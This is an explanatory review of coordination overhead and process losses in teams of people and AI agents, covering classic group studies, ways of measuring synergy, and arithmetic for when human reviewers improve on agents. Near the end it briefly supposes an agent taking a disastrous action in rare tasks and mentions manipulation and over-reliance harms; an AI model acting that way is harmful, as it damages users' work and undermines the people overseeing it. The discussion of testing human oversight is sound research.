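# Coordination overhead and process losses in teams of humans and AI agents

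## How groups lose productivity

When several people work on one task, they often achieve less than their separate abilities would allow. Psychologists call this gap process loss. Some of it is communication overhead, the time and attention members spend telling, asking, reading and waiting instead of doing the task. Some comes from contributions that do not fit together, and some from members who try less hard than they would alone. In offices and software projects, much of this is called coordination overhead. Psychologists have studied such losses in human teams for about a century, and researchers now look for them in teams that mix people with AI agents.

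An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as editing files or running code, rather than only answering questions. Augmentation means that a human and an AI together do better than the human alone. Synergy means that they do better than either one alone, which is harder to achieve and gets harder as the AI improves. If a doctor diagnoses 70 out of 100 cases correctly, an AI system 80, and the two together 75, the team has achieved augmentation but not synergy. Research on human groups can help explain why a team might do worse than one of its members.

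### Potential and actual productivity

Most later work builds on an account by the social psychologist Ivan Steiner, who set it out at full length in the 1972 book *Group Process and Productivity*. It comes down to one line:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Potential productivity is what the team could achieve if it used its members' abilities as well as possible. It depends on the task's demands and on the knowledge, skill and tools members bring. Process loss has two main parts. Coordination loss occurs when members' contributions don't fit together in content, order or timing. Motivation loss occurs when members put in less effort than they would alone.

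Researchers calculate process loss by estimating a group's potential productivity and subtracting its actual productivity, because they can't observe the loss directly. The right estimate of potential depends on how the task combines members' contributions. Steiner classified tasks on this basis, and *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) works out the potential for the main types.

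In an additive task, the group's result is the sum of what its members produce. For example, a person and an agent might split a backlog of customer complaints and answer as many as they can. The group's potential output is the sum of what each member would produce alone, so it doubles when a group of equally productive members doubles in size.

A disjunctive task requires the group to settle on one proposal. For example, a person and an agent may each suggest a cause for a software crash when the team has time to try only one repair. The group's potential equals the performance of its best member, and extra members help less and less. If each member has an independent 50% chance of finding the answer, the chance that at least one finds it is 75% for two members and 87.5% for three. A twenty-first member raises that chance by less than one in a million.

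A conjunctive task succeeds only if every member does. Suppose an agent checks the citations in a court filing, a lawyer checks the facts, and a single error of either kind makes the filing fail. The weakest member limits how well the group can perform, so its potential performance falls as the group grows. If each member independently succeeds 90% of the time, a group of two succeeds 81% of the time and a group of five only 59%. When the work can be divided, matching the parts to members' abilities reduces this loss.

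The type of task also limits how much synergy a team can achieve. On an additive task, a team may waste half its potential and still beat its best member. On a conjunctive task, it cannot beat its best member however well its members work together. On a series of disjunctive problems, it can do so if different members are right about different problems and the team can tell who is right. Teams often can't tell who is right. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck recount a 1954 study of three-man US Air Force crews, which failed to adopt the correct solution in one case out of ten when the pilot had it before the discussion, and in one case out of three when the gunner did. Groups do better when a correct answer is obvious once somebody has proposed it.

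Some groups exceed their estimated potential, but Steiner's equation has no term for this. Hackman and Morris added process gains to the formula in 1975. Such a gain can occur when a weak member works harder than usual to avoid holding the others back.

### Ropes and shouting

The oldest figures on process loss come from men pulling a load. A French agricultural engineer named Ringelmann gathered them in the 1880s, mainly to find out which method of pushing or pulling worked best. Comparing individuals with groups was a side interest. Psychologists long knew his figures only from a short German summary of 1927. Kravitz and Martin (1986) described his original report in *Ringelmann rediscovered*.

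*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that one man pulled 63 kg on average, three together pulled 160 kg, and eight pulled 248 kg. Groups of two reached 93% of the sum of their individual pulls, groups of three 85%, and groups of eight 49%. Steiner noticed that the shortfall grows in step with the number of pairs in the group. It is 9 or 10 kg per pair: a group of two has one pair and falls about 9 kg short, a group of three has three pairs and falls 29 kg short, and a group of eight has 28 pairs and falls 256 kg short.

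The rope data can't be used to determine whether the loss came from poor coordination or reduced effort. A loss that grows with the number of pairs suggests poor coordination, since each pair is another chance to pull at different moments or in different directions. Ringelmann mostly explained it that way, though he knew that motivation might matter too. But the figures would be much the same if each man pulled a little less hard with every person added.

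In *The Ringelmann Effect* (1974), Ingham, Levinger and colleagues repeated Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiment with better equipment, a wooden frame with six pulling stations, angled footrests and a taut rope fixed to a strain gauge. Seventeen groups of six male students took part. Pairs pulled at 91% of their individual average, threes at 82% and sixes at 78%, so most of the drop came with the first two added people. The researchers suspected that their footrests and fixed pulling angle had removed some of the mechanical losses in Ringelmann's set-up.

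The second study used pseudo-groups, in which only one person actually pulled. Each of 36 students was blindfolded and took the first position on the rope. Confederates of the experimenters stood behind him, swaying the rope by an inch or two and making sounds of exertion without pulling. Coordination loss was impossible because nobody else pulled. The students' pull still fell, to 85% of their solo performance when they believed that two others were pulling and 86% when they believed that five were. Compared with the results for real groups, this means that lost effort accounts for about 15 of the 18 percentage points lost at size three and 14 of the 22 lost at size six. These estimates are rough because the procedures of the two studies differed slightly. The figures do not support Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, who cite the same work as evidence that coordination causes most of the loss.

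The experiment still had a weakness, because students who were not pulling stood and watched. A student pulling alone therefore had the largest audience, and an audience can make people try harder. The lone pullers may have been making an unusual effort, and the "groups" may not have been slacking at all.

Latané and colleagues dealt with this by changing the task to making noise and keeping the number of onlookers constant. In their first experiment, students clapped and cheered as loudly as they could. Pairs produced 71% of the sound pressure expected from their members' solo efforts, groups of four 51% and groups of six 40%. In the second, blindfolded students heard a loud recording of shouting through headphones, so they could not tell who else was making noise. In some trials, called pseudo-groups, a student believed he was shouting with others but was alone. Real pairs reached 66% of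 their potential and real groups of six 36%. Students in pseudo-groups shouted at 82% of their solo strength with one imagined partner and 74% with five. The researchers attributed about half of the total loss to faulty coordination and the other half to reduced effort, which they named social loafing.

They also suggested that people loaf because the group shares the credit. If n people share it equally and nobody can see who did what, each member gets only 1/n of the reward for his own extra effort. If so, people should loaf less when others can identify their contributions.

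How much of the loss comes from reduced effort and how much from poor coordination depends heavily on the task. Reduced effort explained most of the loss in pulling a rope with good footrests, but only about half in shouting, where some of the "coordination" loss is just sound waves cancelling out. The participants were also strangers doing a pointless task for a few seconds at a time, and Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck argue that such experiments put groups at a disadvantage. The method is what carries over to other settings. Researchers hold the work constant, change only what people believe about their partners, and measure how much effort drops. They have since asked whether people also loaf when working alongside a machine.

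### Ideas and facts that never reach the group

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that people think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers test this by comparing real groups with nominal groups, in which the same number of people work separately and their ideas are pooled, with duplicates counted once. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, tabulated 22 such experiments. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18, and the other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference. In their own first experiment, German schoolboys spent 15 minutes on ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. When the boys expected to be assessed personally, nominal groups of four produced 84 ideas and real groups of four produced 32. When they expected to be assessed collectively, which makes free riding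 easier, the figures were 65 and 24. Free riding therefore explained some of the loss, but far less than sitting in the same room did. Each condition had only three groups, but the gap between real and nominal groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

In their fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe isolated production blocking, which occurs because only one person can speak at a time, as the main cause of productivity loss in brainstorming groups. People probably forget ideas while they wait or decide that they no longer seem worth saying, and listening to others probably disturbs their own thinking. A shortage of time does not explain the loss, since the groups had voiced more than 90% of their ideas by the twelfth minute at the latest. Letting everyone type at once removes the blocking.

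Groups can also fail to use facts that are split among their members. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points against four for each rival. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Each member had a different pair, so the group together had all eight, and the experimenters had warned members that their information might differ. Only 18% of these groups chose A, and in all seven that did, at least two members had preferred A before the discussion.

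Groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows, and may never hear the knowledge they needed a particular member for. This is partly due to probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members of a group comes up 76% of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to mention whatever supports the choice they already favour.

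### Dependencies and links

Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston (1994) described coordination more generally as managing dependencies among activities. If an agent cannot run a test until a person supplies a password, one activity has to wait for the other. If the person and the agent edit the same file, someone has to decide which version to keep. On this view, the dependencies in a job determine how much coordination it needs, and the number of workers matters only insofar as it affects those dependencies. Four agents rewriting one program may need a great deal of coordination, while four agents translating unrelated leaflets need almost none. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) draws on Malone and Crowston's account in its study of simulated human-AI teams.

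People who plan work tend to underrate the coordination it requires, a habit that Chip Heath and Nancy Staudenmayer named coordination neglect in 2000. As Kotalwar and colleagues summarise it, teams give too little weight to integrating interdependent contributions. For example, a manager might assign five chapters of a report to five writers and set aside no time to reconcile their definitions. Agents may well make the habit worse, because a manager can start another one with a sentence or two and has no hiring or salary to consider first. Someone still has to make the chapters consistent.

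The best-known statement of the problem in software is Brooks's law. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New members need teaching, and the people who can teach them are already behind schedule. Each new member may also have to talk to all the others. A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 possible links, so two people have one link, five have 10 and ten have 45.

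Steiner counted these same pairs among men pulling a rope. In Ringelmann's figures, each pair loses about 9 kg of pull. The eighth man adds 63 kg, but he also forms seven new pairs that reduce the pull by about 63 kg, so he adds nothing overall. The loss per pair is not always fixed, though. In the real groups that Ingham and colleagues tested, it halved between groups of three and groups of six. The formula therefore gives the largest number of links that a team could have to maintain. How many links the team uses, and how much it loses on each, depends on how it arranges its work.

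If one person and four agents all talk to each other, the team has 10 links. Routing everything through the person cuts that to four, but the agents then have to queue for the person's attention. Suppose that each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs six minutes of the person's attention before it can go on. Four agents take up 24 of the person's every 26 minutes, and with perfect timing the team finishes about nine pieces of work an hour. A fifth agent raises that to ten, the most that anyone can handle at six minutes each, and leaves the person no time for other work. A sixth agent only adds waiting.

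### What changes when a member is an AI agent

Some causes of process loss are peculiar to people. Ingham and colleagues had to space out their trials because pulling on a rope is tiring, and an agent does not tire in that way. People may also cut their effort out of resentment. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a "sucker effect", in which members who suspect that others are coasting do less themselves to avoid being exploited. There is little reason to expect an agent to do the same. People also hold back when they fear judgement. In Diehl and Stroebe's second experiment, students working alone on how to improve life in the suburbs offered about 63 ideas in private and 31 when they believed that judges were listening behind a mirror. The human members of a mixed team still have all of these weaknesses.

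Agents may also reduce a group's productivity in new ways. The classic experiments included no machines, so these effects are inferred from how losses arise in human groups. An agent can write more in a minute than a person can read in an hour, and if someone has to read it all, reading becomes the largest part of the job. It may also crowd out the reader's own ideas, much as listening does in a brainstorming group. Agents' speed can also make misunderstandings more disruptive. By the time anyone notices that an agent has misunderstood a request, it may have changed forty files that other agents are already building on, whereas a human colleague might have written only a page.

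Missing context may be the most awkward of these. An agent has only the information in its training, its instructions and the files it opens. That may not include what was said at last week's meeting, or that the client hates the old layout. Much of what the person knows is therefore unshared from the start, as A's good points were in the Stasser and Titus experiment, and the person may not realise that any of it needs saying. The agent may also have found a fact that is recorded deep in a long log that nobody will read. Writing out the background for the agent and reading its log would share most of this information, but both take time that the person had hoped to save by using an agent.

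## How the losses are measured

To measure how much a mixed team loses, researchers need to know what its members could have done without each other. A complete study therefore gives the same tasks, scored the same way, to people alone, the agent alone, and people working with the agent.

Most studies leave out the agent-alone arm. In *AutoAnalysis*, a regularly updated collection of experiments on people working with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found an AI-alone result for only 171 of 1,955 comparisons. The rest can show augmentation but not synergy. They would count a team as successful even if the person added nothing and copied every answer from the AI. Earlier research on AI explanations had the same problem. According to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), explanations had made human-AI teams more accurate only where the AI alone was more accurate than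 the team, so people in those studies would have done better to accept every AI answer.

The choice of tasks can also bias the comparison. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, ran all three arms on programming problems. AI systems alone solved 0.67% of them, 45 experienced programmers alone solved 18.89%, and the same programmers with AI solved 31.11%. These results show clear synergy, but Luo and colleagues included a type of problem only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its test versions and other leading models at most 10%. The study therefore shows that synergy is possible on work that agents of the time could not do, but not how common such work is. Better agents would need a new baseline.

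Researchers have to decide what counts as an agent working alone, because a person has to write its instructions. If that person spends an hour on a careful brief, the agent-alone arm includes an hour of human work.

### A hundred cases

Suppose a person and an agent judge the same 100 cases. The table sorts the cases by who gets them right when working alone, and shows how many of each kind a perfect chooser and an imperfect team would get right.

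| Who is right alone | Cases | Human alone | Agent alone | Perfect choice | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the human | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Only the agent | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total right | 100 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 75 |

The team's score of 75 is 15 points above the human's 60, so augmentation is 15. It is 5 points below the agent's 80, so synergy is −5. Perfect choice would score 90, so process loss is 90 − 75 = 15. In ten of the 15 lost cases, the person overruled an agent that was right, and in the other five, the person deferred to an agent that was wrong. Without the agent-alone arm, a researcher would see only the gain of 15.

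Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort real decisions in much the same way, into eight patterns according to whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were each right. The person must therefore commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the AI is more accurate than the person, and the team always keeps any answer the person and the AI agree on, the team achieves synergy exactly when the person is right more often than wrong in overruling the AI. In the example, the person overrules the agent 15 times and is right five times and wrong ten, which gives the synergy of −5.

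To reach 90, the team would need to know which member was right in each of the 40 disagreements. A rule based on track records would always follow the agent, which has the better record, and score 80. To do better, the team needs some clue about the particular case, such as how confident each member is. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) analyses rules that choose an answer by confidence. In the paper's model, if the two members' errors overlap too much, no such rule can beat the better member, because both are mostly guessing when they disagree. The formula for this limit is exact only for members who do barely better than chance, so it can't show whether a confidence rule could beat 80 in this example. Still, the result means that some of the 15 lost points may be impossible to recover.

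Overlapping errors also lower the best score a team can reach by choosing between the person's answer and the agent's. If the agent's 20 errors all fell among the person's 40, a team that always chose correctly between them would score only 80, the same as the agent alone. The teams in *Who Should I Trust* (2023) beat both the human and the AI by only about 3–4%, partly because there were few cases that just one of the two could get right.

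The ceiling of 90 assumes that the team must pick one of two ready-made answers, so joint work can also exceed it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team may settle on an answer that neither member first proposed. Campagner and colleagues give figures from a study in which orthopaedists in Milan looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. The doctor's first answer and the AI's were both wrong in 14 of 288 judgements, but the final answer was right in ten of those. The doctors also abandoned 16 of the 177 answers that both had got right. Some of these reversals may only reflect a second look at the image, which a doctor without AI could also have taken. Final accuracy was 88%, against 79% for the doctors' first answers and 78% for the AI. The team still fell short of its ceiling, since a perfect choice between the two answers would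 have reached 95%.

### Putting different experiments on one scale

Experiments report results in different units, such as percentages, minutes or marks out of ten. To pool them, researchers often convert each result to Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread of scores within the groups (the standard deviation). If people alone average 60 points, people with an agent average 70, and the standard deviation is 20, the gap is 0.5 standard deviations. Small samples tend to exaggerate this figure, so Hedges' g includes a correction, which reduces 0.5 to 0.48 when each group has ten people. For time and errors, where lower is better, Vaccaro and colleagues reverse the sign so that a positive g means the team did better.

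By convention, a g of 0.5 is a medium-sized effect, but g doesn't measure how much a gain matters. A ten-point gain that gives a g of 0.5 would give a g of about 1 if scores varied half as much. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that putting gains in speed, accuracy and originality on a common scale doesn't make them equally valuable.

Whether a team shows a loss also depends on what it is compared with. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier analysis by the same three researchers, found that teams did better on average than people alone and better than AI alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better. All three findings can be true at once. Suppose that in one experiment the person scores 90 and the AI 50, in another the person scores 50 and the AI 90, and the team scores 80 both times. The team's average is 10 points higher than the person's and the AI's,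 but in each experiment the team scores 10 points less than the better of the two.

### Counting the cost

None of these scores includes what the team spent. In a position paper of August 2026, *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) propose a simple model that does:

utility = collaboration advantage − collaboration disadvantage

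The advantage is the team's result minus that of its best member, which is the synergy in the 100-case example. The disadvantage is the extra resources and effort that working together takes. Emami and colleagues mention the tokens used for messages (the small pieces of text that AI models process and users pay for) and the mental load on people. The disadvantage also includes the time people spend briefing the agent and checking its work, which is hard to measure when one person runs several agents, and the time they spend waiting if they can't use it for anything else.

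Suppose the team had scored 84, for a synergy of 4, and the person had spent three minutes on each case. Compared with the agent alone, the team got four more cases right and used five hours of human time, or 75 minutes for each extra right answer. That might be worthwhile in cancer screening but not in sorting customers' emails, so the subtraction works only after somebody decides how many minutes a right answer is worth.

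Researchers also have to avoid counting the same loss twice. Emami and colleagues had an agent carry out ten research tasks, and in one condition told it to ask the user before every action. It asked 92 questions and scored 0.24 on average, compared with 0.39 when it could not ask any. The replies were automatic prompts to carry on, so the questions interrupted the agent's work without getting it any advice. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the drop suggests that asking questions had already lowered the score. Researchers should therefore add to the measured loss only what the score does not already reflect, such as the time a real user would have spent answering.

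Emami and colleagues suggest a simple proxy for human effort, which is how much a person changes the agent's draft. This can badly underestimate the effort, since someone may spend an hour finding one wrong digit and the measure would record only a one-character edit. They also propose a "review time" score, in which a language model judges how concise the agent's questions are and how long and rambling its reports are, without timing anyone.

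Emami and colleagues also consider the objection that full comparisons are not worth running. On that view, a human-agent team must do better than either two people or two agents, and by enough to justify the experiment. This is a harder test than the usual three-arm comparison of a human-agent pair with one person alone and one agent alone, because a second agent checking the first might supply much of what the person supplies. They propose starting with surveys, logs and case studies, and running a full experiment only when those look promising.

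### The case for testing pairs

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* that developers should test people and AI together much more often, in what they call centaur evaluations. Most benchmarks test a model alone, which rewards systems that replace people and can't show whether a model is helpful or easy to understand. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*.

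The project page of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where both Haupt and Brynjolfsson work, treats performance as a function of two budgets:

Y = f(K, L)

K is the number of tokens and L is the minutes of human time. K is zero in the human-alone arm, and L is zero in the agent-alone arm. Researchers can report how much each extra minute adds to the score without first deciding what a minute is worth. If ten minutes of human help raise a score from 80 to 84, and ten more raise it to 84.5, a manager can use those figures to decide how much human time to provide.

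Such tests are still rare. The lab says this is because studies with people are expensive and hard to repeat, and many machine-learning teams have little experience designing them. *CentaurBench* avoids the expense by replacing the person with a weaker AI model. On seven work tasks, the model under test either does the job itself or writes advice for the weaker one. This can show which models give usable advice, but a weaker model does not get tired or have other work to finish, as a human colleague might.

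Part of the argument for testing human-AI pairs concerns what kind of AI people ought to build, which readers may dispute. The argument about measurement is sound as long as the benchmark also tests the agent alone. A benchmark that compared only people with and without AI could keep showing gains long after the people had stopped contributing anything.

### Finding the loss in the logs

A final score can show that a team lost something but not where, so researchers examine records of what each member did. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built *Collaborative Gym*, software in which a person and an agent share a workspace while they plan a trip, analyse a table of data or write the related-work section of a research paper. Either can act at any time without waiting for a turn. The software logs messages and waiting as actions, alongside searches and edits. The person may be a real user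 or be simulated by a language model that has private information about what the user wants.

Collaborative Gym records whether the team delivers anything within a set number of steps, how good the delivered work is, and how satisfied real users are on a scale of 1 to 5. The quality score can be misleading on its own because it leaves out tasks where nothing was delivered. A team that delivers 70 out of 100 plans with an average score of 0.65 has a higher average than an agent that delivers all 100 at 0.58, but the agent has probably been more useful.

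Kotalwar and colleagues, who use the same software, count a team's messages separately from its other actions. They also count the simulated humans' non-message actions on their own. Many messages and few other actions may point to communication overhead, but a message that only says "thanks" counts the same as one containing information crucial to the project.

Another measure, initiative entropy, describes how evenly members share the lead. A language model picks out the messages that direct the work or establish a shared understanding, and researchers work out each member's share of them, p. For a team of n members, the normalised form is

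H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

The score runs from 0, when one member takes all the initiative, to 1, when everyone takes the same amount. An 80/20 split between two members gives 0.72, whether the person or the agent has the 80%. An even split is not always best, since an expert may have good reason to lead. Versions of the formula also differ. If two members of a three-member team share the initiative equally and the third takes none, the formula above gives 0.63, but Shao and colleagues' original rule gives 0, as it does whenever any member takes no initiative.

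Kotalwar and colleagues also compare each log with a map of acceptable routes to the answer. One score measures how much of a route the team covered, and another measures whether evidence in the log supports the team's final claim. A team with high coverage and low support has probably done useful work that it didn't use in its answer, much like the student groups that failed to pool what they knew about candidate A. A language model assigns both scores, so its mistakes affect them.

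Ju and Aral (2026) describe *Pairit*, an online platform for live experiments that can randomly assign participants to a human or an AI partner. The AI agents can chat and edit a shared document. The platform records the time of every message, each change to the document down to the keystroke, and what people choose to delegate. Researchers set up an experiment in a single file that other laboratories can inspect and rerun. Ju and Aral co-founded the company that runs Pairit, and their evidence that it works comes largely from their own studies. Random assignment shows what happens when an agent replaces a human partner, but to test for synergy, researchers would still have to run the agent alone.

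### Quality, learning and rare harms

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so a team that misspells a name and a team that misses a tumour may get the same score. Message counts and initiative entropy do not measure quality. Tests of finished work often miss defects that take time to matter. For example, a program that passes every test may be nearly impossible to change a year later.

Most experiments are also too short to capture learning. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their pooled figures do not show how working with AI affects people's skills in the long run. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who trusts an assistant, grows cautious after some wrong answers and relaxes again as it proves reliable. A single session captures only one of these levels of trust. Measured augmentation can also rise because people lose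 skill. If a year of relying on the agent lowers the person's solo score from 60 to 50 while the team still scores 75, augmentation rises from 15 to 25.

Rare harms are harder still to measure. If an agent does something disastrous once in 1,000 tasks, there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in an experiment with 200 tasks. A person who lowers the team's average score might still be worth keeping if they stop such an action. To find out whether people do, researchers would have to plant disastrous actions in the work and count how many people miss. Other harms, such as manipulation and over-reliance, build up through repeated use, and *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* argues that tests of single outputs are badly suited to finding them.

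## Theory: when adding a person helps and what it costs

The simplest mixed team is an agent that does the work and a person who reviews it. The reviewer may correct the agent's mistakes but may also change answers that were right. Whether the review helps depends on how often each happens and on how accurate the agent is.

### When a reviewer improves on an agent

Let a be the share of cases that the agent gets right, q the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Then

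team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)q

The first term counts correct answers that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts errors that the reviewer puts right. The agent alone scores a, so the reviewer changes the score by (1 − a)q − af. That is positive only if

q/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of answers the agent gets right for each one it gets wrong. It is 2.7 for an agent that is right 73% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Someone reviewing the 99% agent therefore sees 99 correct answers they could spoil for every wrong answer they could fix.

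In the earlier example of 100 cases, q was 5/20 and f was 10/80, so the ratio q/f was 2. The team needed a ratio above 4 to beat the agent.

In the next table, only the agent changes. The reviewer corrects 60% of errors and spoils 4% of correct answers, a ratio of 15.

| Agent alone | Ratio needed | Agent with reviewer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 | 86.3% | +13.3 |
| 95% | 19 | 94.2% | −0.8 |
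| 99% | 99 | 95.6% | −3.4 |

This reviewer stops being useful once the agent is right about 94% of the time. Agent accuracy varies so much between tasks that the same reviewer can be useful for some tasks in a workplace and not for others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. The required ratio is 3.8 for the training-run checks and only 0.33 for the inference tasks, where almost any competent reviewer would help.

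This arithmetic assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that all errors are equally bad, that the person reviews every case, and that q and f stay the same as the agent improves. Correcting an error means replacing it with the right answer, so a doctor who replaces the agent's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one has not corrected it.

Having the person review only the cases the agent is least sure of can substantially change the team's accuracy. Suppose the 95% agent flags the least certain tenth of its cases and is right in 60% of them. The required ratio among the flagged cases is only 1.5. If the reviewer in the table reviews only those cases, the team scores 97.2%, compared with 94.2% when the same person reviews every case. This works only if the agent can tell which cases are doubtful.

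Review also takes time, and the time needed to gain each extra right answer rises steeply with the agent's accuracy. Suppose a much more careful reviewer still corrects 60% of errors but spoils only one correct answer in 500. This reviewer gains one right answer for every six cases reviewed with the 73% agent, every 36 with the 95% agent, and every 249 with the 99% agent. At three minutes a case, each extra right answer takes 19 minutes with the 73% agent and over 12 hours with the 99% agent.

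### Reviewers do not stay the same

The assumption that q and f are fixed is probably the weakest. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, so checking highly accurate output can become more expensive. Suppose q falls from 60% to 30% as the agent improves from 95% to 99%. The share of correct answers that the reviewer can spoil before review does more harm than good then falls from 3.2% to 0.3%. The paper also cites Bastani and Cachon's finding that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as the AI they supervise gets more accurate. That is plausible, since a reviewer who approves everything unread from a 99% accurate agent will be right 99% of the time.

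A reviewer who comes to trust a good agent should also spoil fewer correct answers. In the extreme case, the reviewer approves everything, so q and f are both zero. The team then scores the same as the agent would alone, and the reviewer's time is wasted.

What reviewers see also affects their judgement. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Top-2 assistance, one form of help, raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain may be due to chance. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

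*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a partial solution to this problem in a fact-checking task, again using cases where the AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's verdict helped most when it was right and did most harm when it was wrong, with no overall gain. Showing them only the evidence the AI had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where its verdict was right, and made no clear difference where it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). If the person's verdict replaces the AI's, q/f is about 3.1 with the evidence and 2.1 without it. The AI's confidence in these cases was at most 62%, so if that confidence was roughly accurate, the required ratio was no more than 1.6. People would then have improved on the AI even without the evidence, but by a wider margin with it.

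### Amdahl's law and the novelty bottleneck

The reviewer condition concerns only one answer at a time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) offers a simple model, based on a rule from computing, of how much human work a long task needs, including the work of telling the agent what to do.

The rule is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. Suppose that a share p of a job can run in parallel on N processors and the rest has to run in sequence. The job then speeds up by a factor of

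S = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

If 70% of a ten-hour job can run in parallel, five processors make it 2.3 times as fast and 100 make it 3.3 times as fast. The job always takes at least three hours, because the other 30% can't be split among processors.

In Liang's version, the processors are agents and the part that can't be shared out is human judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use agents, describes the same effect in words: the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

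Amdahl's law sets an upper limit on speedup, and real teams of agents fall short of it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of language models on jobs whose parts depended on each other to different degrees, with the parts assigned in advance to keep coordination simple. Even on highly parallel jobs, the speedup stayed well below Amdahl's limit, and on highly serial jobs, extra agents gave almost no speedup. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) suggests that teams fall short partly because agents coordinate in ordinary language, which is less precise than the protocols that link processors.

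Liang treats a task as a series of E small decisions. Human effort, H, has four parts: specification (telling the agent what is wanted), verification (checking what it did), correction (fixing its errors) and decomposition (cutting the task into pieces it can handle). A share ν of the decisions is novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person would want. An agent building a website can guess that the menu goes at the top, but not which of two products the owner hopes to stop selling. The person has to settle the novel decisions, which costs effort in proportion to νE. Liang assumes that the other three parts also grow in proportion to the task, so

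H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c's are the effort per decision that goes on verification, correction and decomposition.

A better agent makes the number in brackets smaller, but H still doubles whenever E doubles. Liang's main claim is that human effort can scale in only two ways. It stays constant however large the task if the agent handles everything, and otherwise it grows linearly with the task.

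In one setting of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel, and the agent gets 95% of the routine ones and 30% of the novel ones right. Human effort averages 0.84 units per decision: 0.30 for specification, 0.05 for checking and 0.49 for corrections. A stronger agent that catches most of its own mistakes reduces the total to 0.36, almost entirely by removing corrections. Specification still takes 0.30, so most of the remaining human work is explaining what is wanted. With the weaker agent and 80% novel decisions, the total is 1.99. Elsewhere in the paper, a person working without AI spends one unit per decision, so by that measure the agent would about double the work.

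### How often to check

Longer tasks need more checking and correction because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability p and one failure ruins the result, a run of E steps succeeds with probability p^E. A 100-step run succeeds 36.6% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and 0.6% of the time when each step is 95% reliable.

Liang derives from this a rule for how often a person should check. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at R or above, the person checks every k steps, where

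k = log R / log p, rounded down

With a target of 80%, a task needs a check every 22 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and every four steps if each is 95% reliable. At a given reliability, a task twice as long needs twice as many checks.

As agents improve, the formula makes the frequency of checks fall much faster than the logarithmic decline Liang describes. The interval between checks is two steps at 90% reliability, 22 at 99% and 223 at 99.9%, so a task of 10,000 steps would need about 5,000, 455 and 45 checks respectively. Liang also assumes that each extra nine of reliability takes roughly the same amount of engineering. If so, each extra nine removes about nine-tenths of the remaining checks for the same amount of work. For many tasks, that would matter far more than the fact that the relationship is still a straight line.

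The rule is also too optimistic because it assumes that every check works. With no checks, a task of 110 steps at 99% reliability per step succeeds 33% of the time. Suppose the task is cut into five stretches of 22 steps, and a person checks each one. If the person fixes every bad stretch, the task always succeeds. If the person fixes only 60% of them and never spoils a good one, it succeeds 66% of the time. Checking more often would help, but every check is also another chance to spoil correct work.

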